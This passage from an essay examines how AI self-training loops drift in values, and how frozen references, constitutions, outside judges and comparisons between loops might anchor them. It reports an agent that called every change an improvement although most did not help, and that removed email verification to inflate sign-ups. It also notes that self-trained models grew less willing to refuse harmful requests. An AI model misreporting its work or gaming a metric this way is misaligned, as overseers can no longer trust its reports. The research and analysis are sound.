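| The simulated visitors | 0% | 100% | 113.0 |

The agent described every change as an improvement, although 56% of them had no effect or did harm. In one run, three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The agent then added customer testimonials and similar features, and sign-ups fell to 91, but it recorded six improvements in a row.

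The stronger model judged carefully but lacked the information it needed. In a second task, where the website had to meet five visible requirements, such as a text of 40 to 80 words, the same model made no mistakes. The simulated visitors helped even when the agent learned only whether they had approved a change, and it still reached an average of 110 sign-ups.

Each evaluator had only three runs, and the visitors' score was perfect by definition, because their response was the standard. Park and Choi also invented the formula for how visitors respond, so some of the judge's "mistakes" may have been sensible judgments about real customers that didn't match the formula.

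Han, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, argue more generally that a loop is reliable only if at least one of its stages has an anchor outside the model. A model that criticises its own work has the same blind spots it had when writing it. They contrast failed attempts at self-correction with systems that had an outside signal. Voyager, for example, learned to play Minecraft by writing small programs, running them and keeping the ones that worked.

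The argument is plausible, but it includes no new experiments, and its examples of success and failure come from different models and tasks. Anchoring one stage may also not be enough, because that stage prevents drift only in what it checks.

### Frozen models and written constitutions

Developers can keep a frozen copy of an earlier model and penalise the new model for moving away from it. Write π(y) for the probability that the new model gives answer y, π_ref(y) for the frozen model's probability, and r(y) for the judge's reward. Training then maximises

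average r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)]

It is zero if the two models behave identically. The best possible model under this rule gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Suppose the frozen model chooses a gamble over a safe payment 40% of the time, and the judge scores the gamble one point higher. The new model gambles 45% of the time with β = 5, 64% with β = 1, and 99% with β = 0.2. The judge can move the model only up to a limit, however long training continues.

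That limit disappears if the developers replace the reference with the newest model after every round. With β = 5, each round then multiplies the odds of gambling by e^0.2, or about 1.22. No single round changes the model much, but after 20 rounds it gambles 97% of the time.

The penalty also depends on which prompts the training includes. In a loop that trains only on mathematics, developers compare the two models only on mathematics, so the penalty may not increase when the new model changes how it answers dangerous requests. Liu, Fu and Ho's penalty on the internal features behind refusals was one way to address this. But no penalty of this kind distinguishes improvement from decline, because it measures only how far apart the two models are.

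Unlike a frozen model, a written constitution can state what matters and why, but somebody has to interpret it. Suppose one principle is to respect the user's wishes. An early model interprets this as following instructions. Its successors train on answers that users enjoyed, and after many rounds the latest one interprets it as saying whatever keeps the user talking. The text has not changed, and each model sincerely judges that it complies.

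How much room a rule leaves for interpretation depends on its wording. Park and Choi's judge applied a word limit perfectly, but "harm" and "fairness" require far more judgment from the reader. More specific rules are harder to misread but more likely to give bad results in situations their writers did not foresee.

Developers could have a frozen model interpret the constitution, so that the loop changes neither the text nor the model that interprets it, but that model would repeat its own misreadings indefinitely. They could also attach a few hundred decided cases to the constitution and test every new model on them, keeping some secret so that the loop cannot memorize them. The Hutterites' old sermons serve a similar purpose by preserving an earlier interpretation of scripture.

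### Outside judges

Where no test exists, a loop can depend on a person or a model outside it to judge its work. Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like to replace them with AI models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined whether models can judge AI safety research proposals the way experienced researchers do. Judging research differs from judging values, but in both cases nobody can look up the right answer.

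Ten researchers scored 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. At first, any two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair only 53% of the time. After they discussed their scores in pairs, agreement reached 68% on the judgements they felt most confident about. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with an estimated 77% of these preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%, and most of the others did no better than guessing. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points.

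This gap would matter in a self-training loop because each round's shift is proportional to the judge's agreement with the value in question. If a judge picks the right one of two options with probability p, that agreement is roughly 2p − 1, which is 0.54 for the researchers and 0.20 for Fable 5. A loop with Fable 5 as its judge would move towards the researchers' preferences a little over a third as fast as one judged by the researchers themselves.

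Some of the models' errors were also systematic. Each proposal responded to a question, and the written instructions asked judges not to focus on how well it answered that question. The models had these instructions too, but often focused on this anyway when both proposals responded to the same question. Removing the question raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs with different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs with the same question. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but a judge with this bias would push a loop away from what the researchers wanted.

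Stricter instructions can replace one kind of error with another. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), the older model Llama 3.3 70B recognised every sound research proposal but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a harsher prompt, it recognised 55.6% of the unsound proposals but rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. Newer models also have difficulty judging their own work. *rTaste* (2026), which tested GPT-6 Astra among others, found that agents were better at proposing experiments than at judging them.

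For now, AI models cannot replace human judges on questions like these, though they can screen out some bad work, as the judge of the website did. The human standard is also shaky. The 77% applies only to pairs that one researcher found clear-cut, and a LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

A judge also has to remain outside the group. Someone who works with a group for years may come to share its views, and isolated crews told mission control less over time. A sincere dissenter who remains in the group can provide part of the same check.

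### Comparing separate loops

Agreement between separate groups or models is weak evidence if they share a built-in leaning. A simple calculation shows how weak.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, both equally likely at the outset, and a loop finds the better one 70% of the time. If n independent loops all give the same answer, the odds that it is right are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)^n. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the loops share a built-in leaning which leads all of them to that answer whether or not it is right. The odds become

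(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7^n) ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3^n)

| Loops that all agree | Chance of being right if independent | Chance of being right if they may share a leaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 63% |
| 2 | 84% | 69% |
| 5 | 99% | 62% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 53% |

If ten loops may share a leaning, their unanimous agreement is weaker evidence than a single loop's answer. Ten independent loops would rarely all agree, so when they do, a shared leaning becomes the more likely explanation.

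Developers often take many answers from one model and keep the most frequent. Han and colleagues note that these samples may share the model's biases. Using models from several developers helps, but models from different companies have also shifted in the same direction after talking to themselves. Starting the loops from different views would also help, although a good argument or a strong leaning could still make them converge.

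Disagreement between copies with the same information is a clearer sign of drift, but it can't show which copies have drifted. Correcting the drift therefore requires another anchor.

### When facts stay fixed and values move

New data and tests work best on questions of fact, but the drift that matters most for long reflection is in values. Imagine a valley council that has to divide a river's water between farms and a wetland. One plan would produce 100 tonnes of grain and support 20 pairs of nesting birds, and the other would produce 60 tonnes and support 80 pairs. The council scores each plan as

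w × tonnes of grain + (1 − w) × pairs of birds

where w is the importance it gives to grain. The first plan wins if w is above 0.6. Surveyors can measure the harvest and count the birds every year, which keeps the council's beliefs accurate. If years of private discussion move w from 0.7 to 0.5, the council will reverse its decision, and no measurement will show that anything has gone wrong.

Something like this happened in one run of Park and Choi's experiment, when the agent removed the step in which new users confirm their email address. More simulated visitors signed up, so the change scored as progress on the outside test. The AI judge objected that the change would only add unverified accounts. The test was firmly anchored to sign-ups, but a real business would presumably want genuine customers. Self-training provides stronger evidence, since several models became better at reasoning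 but less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Facts and values are not completely separate. A council that learns that the wetland prevents floods has a reason to change w. Researchers can also test for some failures of conduct. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used public benchmarks for deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and their automated researchers reduced both. But these tests exist because people had already agreed that an AI system should not deceive or flatter its users. Such a test is a fixed reference that can detect a departure from the agreed value, but it cannot show whether the value was right or help with questions on which people disagree.

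Developers could get new data about values by surveying the public every year and training on the answers. In Turgeman and Tirer's mathematics, however, the real data always comes from the same unchanging source, while people's values change. A model trained on yearly surveys would shift with public opinion, even during a moral panic. If most people also discussed moral questions with that model, their survey answers would partly reflect its earlier output, so the survey would no longer come from outside the loop.

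The main anchors for values are therefore fixed references, outside judges and comparisons between loops, all of which depend on values that somebody already holds.

### What a firm anchor costs

An anchor that prevents drift can also prevent improvement. If a society had fixed its values in a powerful AI system in 1800, the system might still be defending slavery. Lock-in, the permanent fixing of one set of values, could be as bad as drift.

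A simple model shows the trade-off. Let x(t) be how far a group's values have moved from where they started. Suppose good reasons move them by 0.1 points per round in a better direction, chance adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the anchor cancels a fraction k of the total distance each round:

x(t+1) = (1 − k) × x(t) + 0.1 + random error

After many rounds the average improvement settles at 0.1 ÷ k, and separate groups scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.5 ÷ √(2k − k²). If k is 1%, the average improvement is 10 points and the standard deviation is about 3.5. If k is 4%, the average improvement is 2.5 points and the standard deviation is about 1.8. Making the anchor four times as strong roughly halves the scatter but cuts the average improvement by three quarters.

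If the steady push of 0.1 points came from a harmful shared leaning instead, the stronger anchor would remove three quarters of the harm. An anchor that responds only to distance reduces harmful drift and improvement alike. The right strength therefore depends on whether the group's reasoning tends to improve its values, which nobody knows at the start.

One reply is to let the anchor move, but slowly and only after review, much as the Amish change their rules. Many small steps can still add up to a large change, as with the frozen model that developers kept replacing. Keeping the original reference as well would help, because reviewers could compare each proposal with it and ask for better reasons the further the proposal departs, while remaining free to approve it.

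Another safeguard is to keep changes reversible. A developer can store a model's old weights and return to them, and a community can keep its old texts, as the Hutterites who restored communal property did. The group then has to postpone any benefit that requires an irreversible step. The protection is also limited, because the people who would have to reverse a change may have drifted too and see no need to reverse it.

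Outsiders have not drifted with the group, so the group could ask for their consent before it acts on its conclusions. They would need to hear the reasons at length, or they might reject anything unfamiliar. They would also need protection from pressure, especially if the group included AI systems that were good at persuasion. Even then, outsiders have prejudices too, and a strict veto would give the existing order a permanent advantage. The people and animals with the most at stake may be unable to answer, because they cannot speak or have not been born.

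A long reflection by all of humanity would have no outsiders. The nearest substitute might be to keep several communities partly separate, so that each could object to the others' conclusions before anyone made them permanent.
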